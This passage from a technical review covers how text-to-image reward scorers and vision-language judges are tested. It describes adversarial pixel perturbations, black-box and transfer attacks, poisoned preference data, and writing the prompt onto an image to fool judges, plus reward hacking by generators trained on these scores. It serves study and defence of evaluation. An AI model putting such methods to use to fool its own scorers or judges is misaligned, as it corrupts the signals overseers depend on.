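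Large general-purpose models can find such faults without this kind of tuning. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) compared them with people at assessing faults of geometry, texture and world knowledge in generated images. Gemini 3 Pro was 84% accurate overall and Claude Opus 4.5 was 81% accurate, compared with 73% for the best human result. GPT-5.2, at 70%, fell between the worst and best human results. Vision models therefore need not miss artifacts, although finding a fault on request is easier than giving it the right weight in a general preference score.

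### Benchmarks of human choices

Most tests, like the accuracy tests published with each scorer, use ordinary human choices and don't target a known fault. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, December 2025) updated this kind of test for newer image models. It has 1,000 text-to-image pairs, with images from models ranging from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

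The team filtered the pairs strictly, in two stages. First, nine vision-language models judged every pair in both orders, and the team discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then compared the images in each remaining pair, and the team dropped pairs with wide disagreement, a near-neutral average or a tied vote. About half passed this second stage. The annotators agreed 95.3% of the time on the final pairs, but only because the team had already removed the contested ones.

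In August 2026, Kan, Wang and colleagues published a newer comparison in *RubricRM*. Their own scorer, also called RubricRM, writes a weighted list of criteria for each prompt and rates both images against it. They also used GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 comparisons, and found mismatched images and wrong labels in it. Three experts relabelled the set, and the verified version keeps only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label.

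| Accuracy, % | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 55.0 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| PickScore | 57.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 |
| UnifiedReward, 9B version | 57.9 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| RubricRM, 9B version | 72.0 | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |

HPSv2's accuracy ranges from 55% to 78%, depending on the pairs. Removing doubtful labels raises every score, and removing easy pairs lowers them. Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers also do worse because they were trained on images from older generators. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) cites HPSv3's fall from 76.9% on its own test set to 60.2% on the new benchmark. The new benchmark has both newer images and deliberately harder pairs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the newer images.

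The filter for easy pairs can also discard pairs on which the nine models agree but are wrong, before any person has seen them. Hu and colleagues argue that the variety of the models and the high threshold restrict the loss to near-trivial cases. That is plausible for most of the discarded pairs, but no one can check without human labels for them. A mistake shared by nearly all the models would be serious, because switching from one model to another during training would not help.

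Average accuracy also masks differences that matter for training. In 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs, both images came from the same image model. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70.4% of those pairs and 79.7% of the others, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 59.1% and 71.0%. The same-model figures are the relevant ones for best-of-n sampling and group-relative training, which compare images from one model. Accuracy also varied by prompt. According to the benchmark's published supplement, it was lowest on prompts from WISE, a set that tests world knowledge, at 47% to 66% depending on the judge.

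The result also depends on how the model is asked for a judgement. *VIEScore2* (2026) has each model rate the two images separately and gives half a point for a tie or an unreadable answer. On the same 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.6-terra scored 61.4%, with 285 ties and 59 unreadable answers. It was right on about 67% of the remaining 656 pairs.

Benchmark accuracy predicts how well a model picks the best of several outputs. When Hu and colleagues had seven models each choose from eight outputs, benchmark accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the quality of the chosen outputs, as measured by each task's own metric. Using GPT-5 to choose raised the image model FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench from 73% to 79%. But choosing among only eight images will seldom reveal a rare fault.

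### Changing one thing at a time

Two separately generated images differ in many ways. Editing a single image and scoring it before and after shows more directly what the scorer responds to. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, did this with vision-language models that rate how well an image matches its instruction. Their benchmark, FRAME, has 500 images from DALL·E 3, which they often generated from an altered instruction so that the match would range from poor to good. They applied eight visible edits, none of which improves the match:

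- brightening the image, or changing its mid-tones
- adding black borders
- drawing boxes around objects
- applying a beauty filter to people
- writing "Reference Image", a keyword or the whole instruction on the picture

Writing the whole instruction on the picture had the most consistent effect, raising all eight judges' average scores in every domain. The increase varied widely, with GPT-4.1's average for illustrations going from 1.62 to 1.73 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's average for animals going from 0.83 to 1.74. Boxes raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05 but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-32B's average in three of four domains. The beauty filter's effect ranged from −8.3% to +3.8%.

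Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge is vulnerable. The evidence is strong for written instructions but more mixed for the other edits. Hwang and colleagues count any rise in a domain's average as a success, however small, and random variation alone would produce a rise about half the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the most robust judge by this measure, the average rose in 65% of cases.

Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes only reduced the gain from a written instruction from 5.8% to 5.3%, and with step-by-step reasoning the gain was 6.0%. The problem also remained when judges compared two images. In four of the five domains, a set of images that had tied with or lost to another set won after the edit. All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

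### Faults that the test set leaves out

Accuracy can't expose a bias that the human labels share, because a scorer gains accuracy by copying it. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked faces that they believed were all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, they tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image fidelity. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 face images. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference scorer, MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, it ranked fourth (0.30).

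Ordinary pairs can also hide a scorer's bias towards attractive images, because the more attractive image is often the better match for the prompt. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separated attractiveness from prompt match by rewriting 300 captions to ask for things people normally avoid, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. For one prompt requesting a badly lit, noisy picture, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to an image that complied and 11.56 to a polished image that did not.

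Some faults appear only when a judge compares more than two images at once. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language judges three good images for a prompt, then added a fourth that the same judge had rated below the top two. A consistent judge would keep its choice among the original three. In 40.1% of sets, Qwen3-VL-8B's winner depended on which of up to fifty worse images was added. This fell to 9.0% when the added images were fifty near-identical copies of one image. Across five judges, the gap was 22 to 31 percentage points. A single added image changed the winner no more often than a copy did, so revealing the problem required trying many images. The problem nearly vanished when the judge compared two images at a time, in both orders, and its answers were combined.

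Even when image pairs can reveal a fault, it may be too rare in the benchmark to change a scorer's average accuracy noticeably. Suppose that 20 pairs in a 1,000-pair benchmark set a clean image against a faulty one, and that a scorer gets all 20 wrong but 80% of the others right. Its accuracy is 78.4%, compared with 80% for a scorer that also gets 80% of those 20 right. The 1.6-point difference is smaller than the sampling error of about 2.5 points, but training an image generator on the first scorer could make those faults common in its output.

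If a fault occurs in one image in 10,000, a benchmark of 2,000 randomly sampled images has an 18% chance of containing it. A training run that samples a million images would produce it about 100 times at the starting rate, and more often once the scorer rewarded it. Collecting faulty images on purpose, as Hong and colleagues did, solves this problem, but only for faults that someone has already noticed. A scorer could pass every such test and still overrate a kind of image that no current model produces.

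## How far small deliberate changes to an image move its score

Researchers can also look for a scorer's errors without first guessing what they are. They take an ordinary image and compute a small change that raises its score. If people would barely notice the change, nearly all of the rise is error.

### Why tiny changes add up

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen to move a model's output as far as possible. For a scorer r and a prompt c, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises

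r(x + δ, c), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here i runs over all the pixel values, three per pixel in a colour image, and ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values in an ordinary image file range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

For small changes the score is nearly linear:

r(x + δ, c) ≈ r(x, c) + Σ g_i δ_i

where g_i is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises with pixel value i. Each term is largest when δ_i has the full size ε and the same sign as g_i, so the best available gain is about

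ε · Σ |g_i|

A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 values. If each changes by 8/255, the gain is about 24,700 times the mean absolute gradient, so no single value needs much influence. HPSv2's scores for the handbag pair in Hong and colleagues' artifact test differed by 0.063. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a mean absolute gradient of 0.0000026 would be enough to close that gap.

Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. If all the gradients were equally large, noise with random signs would typically change the score by about 887 (√786,432) times ε times the gradient, which is 1/887 of the deliberate change. A scorer whose scores change little under random noise may therefore still be easy to attack.

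The number of pixels matters less than this arithmetic suggests, because many scorers first shrink every image to a fixed size. This spreads the gradient of a large image over more pixels but leaves its sum about the same. The linear formula also becomes less accurate as the budget grows, because the gradient changes as the image does, so stronger attacks recompute the gradient several times.

### What the attacker can see

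With full access, the attacker has the scorer's weights and can compute the gradient exactly. This is realistic for PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, whose weights are public. With query access, the attacker can only submit images and read their scores, and has to find an effective change by trial and error. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a different scorer and relies on the two having similar errors, so the attack needs neither the target's weights nor its scores.

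People who contribute training data can also manipulate scores. In *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), scorers trained with 2% of preference pairs poisoned favoured the planted content in at least 88% of test pairs.

### Comparing scorers with different scales

Raw gains can't show which of two scorers is easier to move, because a gain of one point means something different on each scale. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim (2026) report that images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 24.0 on HPSv2.1, 21.0 on PickScore and −0.15 on ImageReward for one set of prompts.

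One way to compare scorers that use different scales is to count flipped pairs. The tester perturbs the lower-scoring image in each pair and records how often it overtakes the other. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't affect the result. Another way is to divide the gain by the standard deviation of the scorer's scores on unperturbed images. This also removes the scale, but the result depends on which images are used. A set that ranges from ruined to excellent images has a large standard deviation, which makes every gain look small. For best-of-n sampling and group-relative training, the relevant standard deviation is that of images made for a single prompt.

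In a leaderboard test, researchers perturb all the images from one generator and count how many places that generator climbs. This measures the practical harm to a public ranking, but the result depends on how close the competing generators' scores were before the change.

These measures can rank scorers differently. Suppose scorers A and B both have a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and each is tested on ten pairs of images whose scores differ by 0.4. The attack on A adds 0.5 to every lower-scoring image, so all ten pairs flip and the average gain is 0.5. The attack on B adds 6 to one lower-scoring image and 0.1 to each of the other nine, so only one pair flips, but the average gain is 0.69. A ranks pairs less reliably under attack, but B may be more dangerous to train on because the generator could learn to produce more images like the one that gained 6.

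The choice of budget can also change how scorers rank for robustness, since one may be steadier at 2/255 and another at 10/255. *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024) therefore combines the gains at 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 10/255 into one figure. The paper also notes that slight noise doesn't change the label a classifier should give an image, but it may make the image slightly worse. An ideal scorer would then lower its score a little, so an unchanged score can also be wrong.

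### Attacks on image-quality metrics

A limited search found no published test of attacks on PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and HPSv3 under the same conditions. Most of the evidence comes from no-reference image-quality metrics, networks that rate an image without using a prompt or an undamaged original. Like preference scorers, they are trained on human judgements, but they mostly rate photographs for faults such as blur and compression, and many were trained on only about 10,000 images.

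Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) ran the main benchmark, *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*. They tested 13 image metrics and two video metrics against nine attacks that had full access to the metric, most of them limited to pixel changes of 10/255. To compare the metrics, they rescaled each one's scores on unattacked images to run from 0 to 1 and mapped them to a common distribution. All 15 metrics were susceptible, and the table shows seven.

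| Metric | Average gain (lower is steadier) | Robustness score (higher is steadier) |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| META-IQA | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| VSFA | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FPR | 2.59 | −0.23 |

On average, the attacks raised FPR's score by 2.6 times the full range of its clean scores, and MANIQA's by a tenth of its own range.

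MANIQA is the steadiest of the 15 by average gain, but META-IQA is the steadiest by robustness score, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the largest allowable change to the actual change. Converted back from logarithms, the scores correspond to a typical change of about 7% of the allowable maximum for META-IQA and about 10% for MANIQA. The two rankings probably differ because of how the measures treat direction and large changes. Average gain counts a fall in score as negative, so attacks that lowered MANIQA's scores offset rises elsewhere. The robustness score ignores direction, and its logarithm gives less weight to a few very large changes.

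CLIP-IQA is the only one of the 15 metrics built on CLIP, the backbone of several preference scorers. Its score changed least under the three attacks that repeatedly followed the gradient within a fixed limit on the change to the image, though its robustness was only average overall. Antsiferova and colleagues also found that the more robust metrics often crop or shrink the image first, though SPAQ also crops and ranked 11th by robustness score.

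The two video metrics, VSFA and MDTVSFA, have the same backbone and almost the same number of parameters, but VSFA was trained on one dataset and MDTVSFA on four. VSFA's average gain was three times as large as MDTVSFA's. More varied training data may therefore help, although MDTVSFA also has an extra step that maps its scores to each dataset's scale.

Antsiferova and colleagues measured the damage to attacked images with simple formulas that compare each image with its original, not with human ratings, so their benchmark shows that scores rose but not exactly how perceived quality changed. Noise seldom improves a photograph, so the error in the score is probably at least as large as the gain. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024), a later benchmark of 25 defences, also describes existing metrics as not robust to such attacks.

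Recent vision-language judges have the same weakness. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) raised one judge's average quality score from 63 to 99 out of 100 with changes of at most 8/255. Scores for the other eleven combinations of model and scoring method rose by 1 to 14 points.

### Attacks without the weights

Hiding a metric's weights gives limited protection if people can still query it. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked four metrics with up to 10,000 queries per image and a perturbation limit of 3/255. They lowered the scores of good images and raised those of bad ones. On CSIQ, a set of artificially damaged photographs, the attack reduced the metric TReS's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.91 to −0.28, so TReS tended to rank the better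 images lower.

TReS's correlation also fell at smaller budgets, to 0.60 at 1/255 and 0.08 at 2/255. The average change in its score was 19% of the largest possible change at 1/255, 36% at 2/255 and 49% at 3/255. This change is nearly proportional to the budget at first and then flattens, as expected from the linear formula. Each attack used only 50 images, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

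Ran and colleagues then tested each metric on the images they had built to fool the other metrics. The table shows the average change in score on CSIQ, again as a percentage of the largest possible change.

| Attack built on | DBCNN | UNIQUE | TReS | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBCNN | 44 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| UNIQUE | 6 | 45 | 7 | 8 |
| TReS | 9 | 6 | 49 | 9 |
| LIQE | 5 | 4 | 6 | 32 |

The table's diagonal shows how much each attack changes the score from the metric it queried, and the other entries show how much the attack transfers to other metrics. No transferred change in score exceeds 9%. If this held for preference scorers, a second scorer would be a good check on the first, because image changes made to shift one score would rarely shift the other much.

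Transfer can be much stronger, however. In *SEGA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used three metrics together to build changes aimed at a fourth, without using its weights. On one set of photographs, these changes moved the fourth metric's scores by an average of 10 to 18 points out of 100. The study's budget of 0.03, or 7.7/255, was more than twice that of Ran and colleagues, so the larger effect doesn't come only from combining metrics.

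In their results, which metric looks more robust also depends on the measure. The attack moved LIQE's scores by 15 points and DBCNN's by 10, but it disturbed LIQE's ranking of the images much less. The rank correlation between scores before and after the attack was 0.83 for LIQE and 0.56 for DBCNN. LIQE is a transformer, while the three metrics used to attack it were convolutional networks, an older design. Liu and colleagues think this difference made the attack transfer less well to LIQE.

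If similar networks share errors, PickScore and HPSv2 should be poor checks on each other. According to *ReNO*, both start from the same version of CLIP, ViT-H/14. ImageReward and HPSv3 have different backbones, so image changes designed to shift PickScore may transfer less well to them. This is a guess based on the architectures, and measuring how well changes transfer between each pair of the four scorers would be an easy way to test it.

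### Whether image generators act like attackers

One objection to this evidence is that an image generator has less freedom than an attacker, who can set every pixel of a single picture. A generator has to use the same weights for every prompt, and it may be unable to produce the fine noise that an attack requires. If so, a scorer could be easy to attack and still be safe to train on.

Reward backpropagation follows the same gradient as an attack on the pixels. Let g be the score's gradient with respect to the pixels, and let J be the matrix of the pixels' derivatives with respect to the image model's weights. A small training step of size η changes the weights by η Jᵀg. To first order, this changes the image by η J Jᵀg and raises its score by η‖Jᵀg‖². The training step therefore moves the image in the attack's direction g, after J Jᵀ has reshaped it to favour changes that the image model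 can easily make. How much of the attack survives this reshaping depends on the image model, and we can't determine it from the formula alone.

Shared weights do make the problem harder for the optimiser. Antsiferova and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how much, because it includes attacks that add one fixed pattern to every image. It measures an attack's strength by how far the distribution of scores shifts, with zero meaning no shift. For all 15 metrics, a pattern optimised over many images was weaker than a ten-step attack computed separately for each image. The difference was large for NIMA (−0.02 against 1.20) but small for LinearityIQA (1.02 against 1.28). An image model falls between these cases because its changes can vary with the prompt but can't be optimised separately for each picture. Optimising the starting noise, as *ReNO* does, is closer to an ordinary attack because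 it treats each picture separately.

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 by reward backpropagation and tracked HPSv2's sharpness during training, meaning how much its score drops when the image moves a short distance in the worst direction. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, which they used as proxies for human preference. This fits the idea that training pushes images onto narrow peaks in HPSv2's score, where it overrates them.

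The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Sharpness and image quality may both drift during training, which would correlate them even if neither caused the other. Kim and Sim also chose the one-step version of their sharpness measure because it tracked the other scorers best, which tends to inflate the correlations.

The same problem has occurred in other fields without any attacker. *BiRQA* (2026) cites image restoration work in which training on a vulnerable quality metric lowered real quality or produced visible artifacts. Antsiferova and colleagues note that optimising LPIPS, a widely used measure of how similar two images look, made images brighter.

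The reply is less convincing for policy-gradient training, which has something like query access. The image model is unlikely to generate samples that contain a precise pattern across hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

Neither kind of training limits how much each pixel can change, though, so both can also exploit large, visible changes that these attacks rule out. Resistance to small changes gives little protection against these larger ones. MANIQA, for example, had the lowest average gain of the 15 metrics but did worse than chance in Hong and colleagues' artifact test.

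## What image models do when trained against a score

Attacks on single images show that scorers have errors, but not that an image model will learn to exploit them. To test whether it does, researchers train an image model on one score and, at intervals, generate images for a fixed set of prompts. They rate these images with the training scorer and with several held-out scorers not used in training. If all the scores rise together, the images are probably improving. If the training score keeps rising while the others level off or fall, the model has probably begun to exploit the scorer, and the version to keep is the one from just before the scores diverged.

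Gao and colleagues used this design for text, but their gold model had labelled the proxy's training data, so its scores were the true preferences by definition within the experiment. Image researchers have no such model. Their held-out scorers are also imperfect predictors of human preference, and often give conflicting results for the same run.

### Four runs on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Janus-Pro builds an image from a sequence of tokens, much as a chatbot writes text, whereas a diffusion model removes noise. The reward was the preference score HPSv2 in one run, the object detector Grounding DINO in another, the prompt-matching model ORM in a third, and HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together in a fourth. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

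In the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the LAION aesthetic score but clearly lowered the Grounding DINO and ORM scores. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the training score but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and the image-quality score DeQA. Three other held-out scores (PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward) did not rise consistently in any run. The run that combined training scores made smaller, steadier gains. The trends were similar in the 7-billion-parameter version.

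Whether the HPSv2 run looks like a success therefore depends on which held-out score is used to check it. It would look like a success if checked only against the aesthetic predictor, but a failure if checked only against Grounding DINO.

Hong and colleagues plot the HPSv2 run only up to step 1,200, because its scores began to collapse shortly afterwards. A model that exploits a scorer should still get high scores from it, so if the HPSv2 score was among those that collapsed, the training had probably also become unstable.

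The images had faults that people who train on these scores have long known about. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated, unrealistic colours, even when Grounding DINO was added. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simpler scenes with the requested objects in the middle, which makes sense because a detector's score doesn't reward scenery. All four runs produced artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. This fits the results on Hong and colleagues' 202 image pairs, where HPSv2 did no better than chance at scoring the clean image higher.

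### Better for a small model, worse for a larger one

Hong and colleagues then tested the trained models on WISE, the set of prompts that require world knowledge. For example, "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. These count for 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the total score.

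| Trained on | 1B total | 7B total | 7B consistency | 7B realism | 7B aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

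HPSv2 training improved the small model on all three ratings, including realism, which rose from 0.355 to 0.452. It made the larger model's images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. This is possibly because the small model's images were so poor at first that training against even a crude score could improve them. After HPSv2 training, the small model still scored well below the untrained large one. Scorers are also more accurate when two images differ greatly in quality, so they should be most useful early in training, when large improvements are still possible. But training may also have changed the two models by different amounts, which would produce the same pattern.

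The large model's total fell slightly, from 0.469 to 0.451, but with equal weights for the three ratings it would have risen from 0.511 to 0.515. Its realism fell by more, and that drop doesn't depend on the weights. Two other benchmarks in Hong and colleagues' supplement, both using AI judges, also scored the large model lower after training against HPSv2. Its LMM4LMM total fell from 0.981 to 0.956, and its EvalAlign faithfulness score fell from 0.869 to 0.854. The small model's LMM4LMM total rose, and its EvalAlign faithfulness score fell slightly.

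The ORM results are harder to reconcile with the training curves. HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor and DeQA all fell when the small model was trained on ORM, which Hong and colleagues read as a sign of reward hacking. Yet GPT-4o rated that model's images as more realistic than the untrained model's (0.475 against 0.355) and more attractive (0.506 against 0.379). Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Otherwise, either the three scorers or GPT-4o were wrong about the images. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models, so the drop in held-out scores is a reason to inspect the images but doesn't prove that they got worse.

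### Other models and newer scorers

Researchers have reported such failures since they introduced these training methods. When the developers of DRaFT, a reward-backpropagation method from 2023, used it to optimise the LAION aesthetic score, the image model learned to produce very similar high-scoring images. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) describes that result and reports a different failure in its own experiments. Training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with DRaFT or ReFL often produced overdetailed images with high-frequency noise, a fine grain that the prompt hadn't called for.

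In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), policy-gradient training on HPSv2 again produced oversaturation, this time in a flow model, FLUX.1-dev. Image quality began to collapse at around step 160, while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward went wrong later. The paper attributes this to HPSv2 giving the images in a group closer scores than UnifiedReward does, because group-relative training magnifies small differences.

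Newer scorers haven't removed the problem. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image produced after 500 steps of training on HPSv3 that scores highly for its polish but misses details of the prompt. One image is little evidence of how often this happens. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* gives better evidence, because it tests a recent scorer on two strong image models, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. The scorer uses a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model trained on votes from Arena, a public site where people compare image models. When the team optimised FLUX.2-dev for this scorer alone, or for PickScore alone, the training score kept rising while quality soon levelled off and then declined.

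The table shows how often two AI judges preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 1,000 prompts. A figure of 50% means no overall change, and sampling error is about 3 points either way.

| Image model and training score | Gemini 3.5 Flash, % | GPT-5.4, % |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Arena scorer | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Ideogram-4, Arena scorer | 26.6 | 28.5 |
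| Ideogram-4, PickScore | 33.4 | 40.3 |

These figures come from the best of five checkpoints in each run, so they overstate how well the training worked. Even so, neither score clearly improved either model. The judges disagree about which run made FLUX.2-dev worse, but they agree that both runs made Ideogram-4 worse. Ideogram-4 was the stronger model before training, scoring 1204 on Arena's leaderboard against 1133 for FLUX.2-dev, so the stronger model lost more, as with Janus-Pro. The results for the two models aren't directly comparable, however, because the training settings differed and the Ideogram-4 runs included an extra reward for rendering text correctly.

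Training only on a score for prompt content did no better. When FLUX.2-dev was trained only on a checklist of what the prompt requested, it won 37% of comparisons under both judges. Its images lost detail and sometimes left out the requested style or scenery, much like Janus-Pro's simplified scenes.

The same team examined 205 failures from a run that combined the preference score with checks on prompt content, and found two recurring faults. One was garbled text that nobody had asked for, such as meaningless lettering on a napkin. The other was a drift towards photographs. For example, a prompt for an illustration in the style of the children's author Elsa Beskow produced an image that looked like a film still. A viewer who hadn't seen the prompt might not notice the second fault, because the image is attractive.

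### Comparing methods at the same score

Plotting scores against training steps makes methods hard to compare, since a slow method may look safer just because it has done less optimising. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, instead plotted the held-out score against the training score, a test they call cross-reward generalization. Of two methods with the same training score, the one with the higher held-out score has probably exploited the scorer less.

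They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in three settings:

- on the LAION aesthetic score, with ImageReward held out
- on HPSv2, with PickScore held out
- on PickScore, with HPSv2 held out

The paper's own method, TDPO, estimates a separate reward for each denoising step. It kept a higher held-out score than the policy-gradient method DDPO and the reward-backpropagation method AlignProp in all three settings. For the aesthetic score, this was also true on animals that weren't in the training prompts.

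The test counts both a fall and a slow rise in the held-out score as signs of over-optimisation. A slow rise may show that a method is inefficient, but it isn't reward hacking in the sense of making images worse. Over-optimisation is also easy to find in the aesthetic run, because the aesthetic predictor doesn't read prompts and ImageReward can fall when the model starts to ignore them.

TDPO did much worse in a later comparison. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with several methods on the LAION aesthetic score, stopped each run when the score reached about 6.0, and then applied 12 other measures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward of 0.916 before this training. DDPO left it almost unchanged at 0.897, while TDPO reduced it to 0.676. DDPO also scored slightly higher than TDPO on HPSv2 (0.266 against 0.261), but TDPO scored higher on PickScore (21.31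 against 20.99).

Two papers using the same training score and the same held-out score, ImageReward, rank DDPO and TDPO in opposite orders. They used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, and probably different settings for the competing methods. In each paper, the newly proposed method comes out ahead. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so any one paper's ranking is weak evidence. There is better evidence that all the established methods lose something by some measure, because different teams have found it.

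### Whether following the gradient makes hacking worse

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues suggested that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than policy-gradient training because they use the scorer's gradient directly.

One study trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods, using 1.5 million prompts. People then compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. One of the methods, reward weighting, trains on the original model's images in proportion to their scores. Another, RAFT, trains on the current model's highest-scoring images.

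| Method | ImageReward (training score) | LAION aesthetic score (held out) | Place with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward weighting | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

DRaFT and the policy-gradient method reached nearly the same training score, which makes them the most useful comparison. DRaFT lowered the aesthetic score below the untrained model's, whereas the policy-gradient method raised it, and raters preferred the policy-gradient images. ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but ranked fourth with raters.

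This supports the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the gradient as the cause. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' policy-gradient method also tightly limited each update and kept the image model's original training loss to curb over-optimisation. It converged in about 1,000 steps, compared with about 4,000 for DRaFT. The raters also compared each rival only with the policy-gradient method, so the ranking doesn't show whether ReFL's images were worse than the untrained model's, as reward hacking would require.

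Policy-gradient training does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. None of Hong and colleagues' four runs used a scorer's gradient, and neither did the FLUX.1-dev run that went wrong at step 160 or the runs on FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared images from DDPO and AlignProp at the same aesthetic score of about 7, both methods produced only a narrow range of styles, backgrounds and sunlight. They also found that making 100 DDPO updates per round of sampling instead of two raised the training score faster but made over-optimisation worse. Both versions had the same access to the scorer, so the difference came from the number of updates made on each batch of images.

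In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score using several methods. ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but their images became much less varied and matched the prompts much less closely. DDPO never reached a comparable score, and its images still lost variety quickly.

In a second experiment, they limited how often each method could query the aesthetic predictor. All the methods used a KL penalty, and the figures are averages over three runs.

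| Method | Uses a gradient | Aesthetic score (training score) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a policy-gradient method | no | 6.63 | −1.35 |
| SEIKO-UCB | yes | 7.49 | −1.08 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | yes | 7.80 | −1.69 |
| SQDF-UCB | yes | 7.87 | 1.10 |
| SQDF-Bootstrap | yes | 7.87 | 1.14 |

PPO ended with about as low an ImageReward as the two SEIKO versions, although it gained much less on the aesthetic score. This result is uncertain because PPO's ImageReward had a standard deviation of 1.30 across runs. Kang and colleagues' SQDF followed a gradient and had the highest aesthetic score, yet kept a high ImageReward. SEIKO and SQDF both took their gradients from a learned stand-in for the aesthetic predictor, so the stand-in alone can't explain why SEIKO's ImageReward was so much lower. How a method uses the gradient, and what else restrains the training, seems to matter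 more than whether it uses one.

The gradient may affect which faults appear more than whether any appear. Oversaturation and repeated styles occur in training with or without it. Fine noise appears in these studies only with ReFL and DRaFT, as expected if sampling rarely produces precise pixel patterns. However, the evidence for this difference is only a few example images. A simple test would be to measure the high-frequency content of images from both kinds of training at the same score.

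### How much a held-out score can reveal

Suppose training changes an image model's true quality by q. It also changes the errors that the training scorer and the held-out scorer share by s, and the errors peculiar to each by p and h. Then

change in training score = q + s + p
change in held-out score = q + s + h

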